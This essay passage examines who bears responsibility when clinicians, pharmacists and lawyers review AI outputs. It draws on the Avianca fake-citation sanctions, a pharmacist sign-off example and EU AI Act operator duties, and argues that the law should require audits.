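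In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) argues that having doctors review AI outputs moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. Even a doctor with full power to override a tool can have good reasons not to. In one example, a doctor scanning a patient's thyroid sees a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probably cancerous. Agreeing with the tool may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Disagreeing means writing a justification, and if the tool turns out to be right, the patient suffers from the delay and the doctor may be liable for it.

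The AEPD's test for whether a review counts is also a fair guide to how much blame the pharmacist who approved daily methotrexate deserves. A pharmacist who had two minutes, the patient's message and a reference work, but approved the dose without reading it, deserves a large share of the blame. If the company had cut the time to 20 seconds or reprimanded pharmacists for rejecting answers, most of the blame would belong to the company.

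### The case for personal responsibility

The best reply to Elish and Toro-Tobon is that some decisions need a person to be responsible for them. Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard make this case in an *Annals of Internal Medicine* commentary, summarised in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but argue that treatment is different because it means choosing which risks a particular patient should take. Guidelines come from trials whose participants may have been healthier than this patient or wanted different things. Good doctors therefore often depart from the textbook answer, and "someone must answer for that deviation."

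They also think that responsibility improves the decision. A doctor who will have to answer for the result weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences, and one who expects to see the patient again considers which choice would preserve the relationship if the outcome were bad.

This is a good argument for having a doctor decide on treatment, but it gives less support to sign-off in general. Parsons and Rodman add that doctors truly own a decision only if they think it through themselves and have "a stake in its outcome." A pharmacist who signs 240 answers a shift for strangers has a licence at stake but little time to reason, and will probably never hear what happened. The claim that a personal stake improves decisions is plausible, but the commentary supports it with argument rather than measurements. Junior clinicians caught no more hallucinations when the stakes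 were higher, but this is only weak evidence against the claim, because the danger was to simulated patients, not to the clinicians.

Court filings offer a clearer example of personal responsibility. In a lawsuit against the airline Avianca, the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for legal research and received court decisions that did not exist. He wasn't admitted to practise in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without checking the decisions. A lawyer who signs a federal court filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. He particularly objected that they stood by the cases after the other side said it could not find them.

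LoDuca had not used ChatGPT, but blaming him was fair because he could have found the problem in minutes by looking up the cases. He had the time and tools to do this, and the power to hold the filing back. A doctor judging whether an AI system gave the right weight to an ambiguous scan has no such quick check. So courts have good reason to hold lawyers to a stricter standard for invented citations than medical boards should apply to doctors for subtle errors of judgement.

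Punishing individual lawyers has not kept material invented by AI out of court filings. By the end of 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed several hundred court decisions worldwide that dealt with such material. Lawyers' use of AI also grew, so the count can't show whether the penalties deterred anyone. In July 2025, Judge Anna Manasco in Alabama decided that fines were too weak a deterrent and removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations. She did not sanction their firm, which had warned its lawyers about the risk. A firm could also run software that looks up every citation before anyone can file.

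### What continuous review asks of the operator

Under sign-off, the pharmacist is responsible for judging each answer. If pharmacists instead read only 100 of the service's 1,000 daily answers, no pharmacist decides to release the other 900. The operator makes that decision when it chooses how many answers to have reviewed, so it should be responsible for errors in those 900. A pharmacist who audits answers is responsible only for reading the sample carefully and reporting what they find.

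The AI Act puts several such duties on operators of high-risk systems, which apply from the same dates as Article 14. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, operators must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Operators must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must tell the developer and the authorities and suspend its use. They must report serious incidents immediately. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on how developers should plan their monitoring after release.

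Finding a fault gives the operator further obligations. If an auditor finds that an answer about warfarin left out the bleeding warning, other patients have probably received the same advice. The operator can search its logs for those patients and warn them, but the auditor usually cannot. The operator should also decide in advance how many harmful errors would make it stop the service, and name a manager who can give that order. Without a named manager, an operator could use continuous review to spread responsibility so widely that nobody is accountable.

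Audits also carry a legal risk for the operator. Once its records show about eight harmful errors a day among unread answers, it can't credibly tell a court that it didn't know. A competitor that never ran audits would have no such records. Voluntary audits could therefore give operators a legal advantage for not auditing, which is a good reason for the law to require audits.

The American Medical Association wants such a requirement for the tools that health insurers use to review claims for care. Its *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* calls for a full audit at least once a year and after any material change to the model, its training data or the relevant clinical guidelines. The audits after changes matter more for a service like this one. If an update caused ten errors a day and nobody checked until the next annual audit, up to 3,650 patients could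 receive a faulty answer in the meantime.
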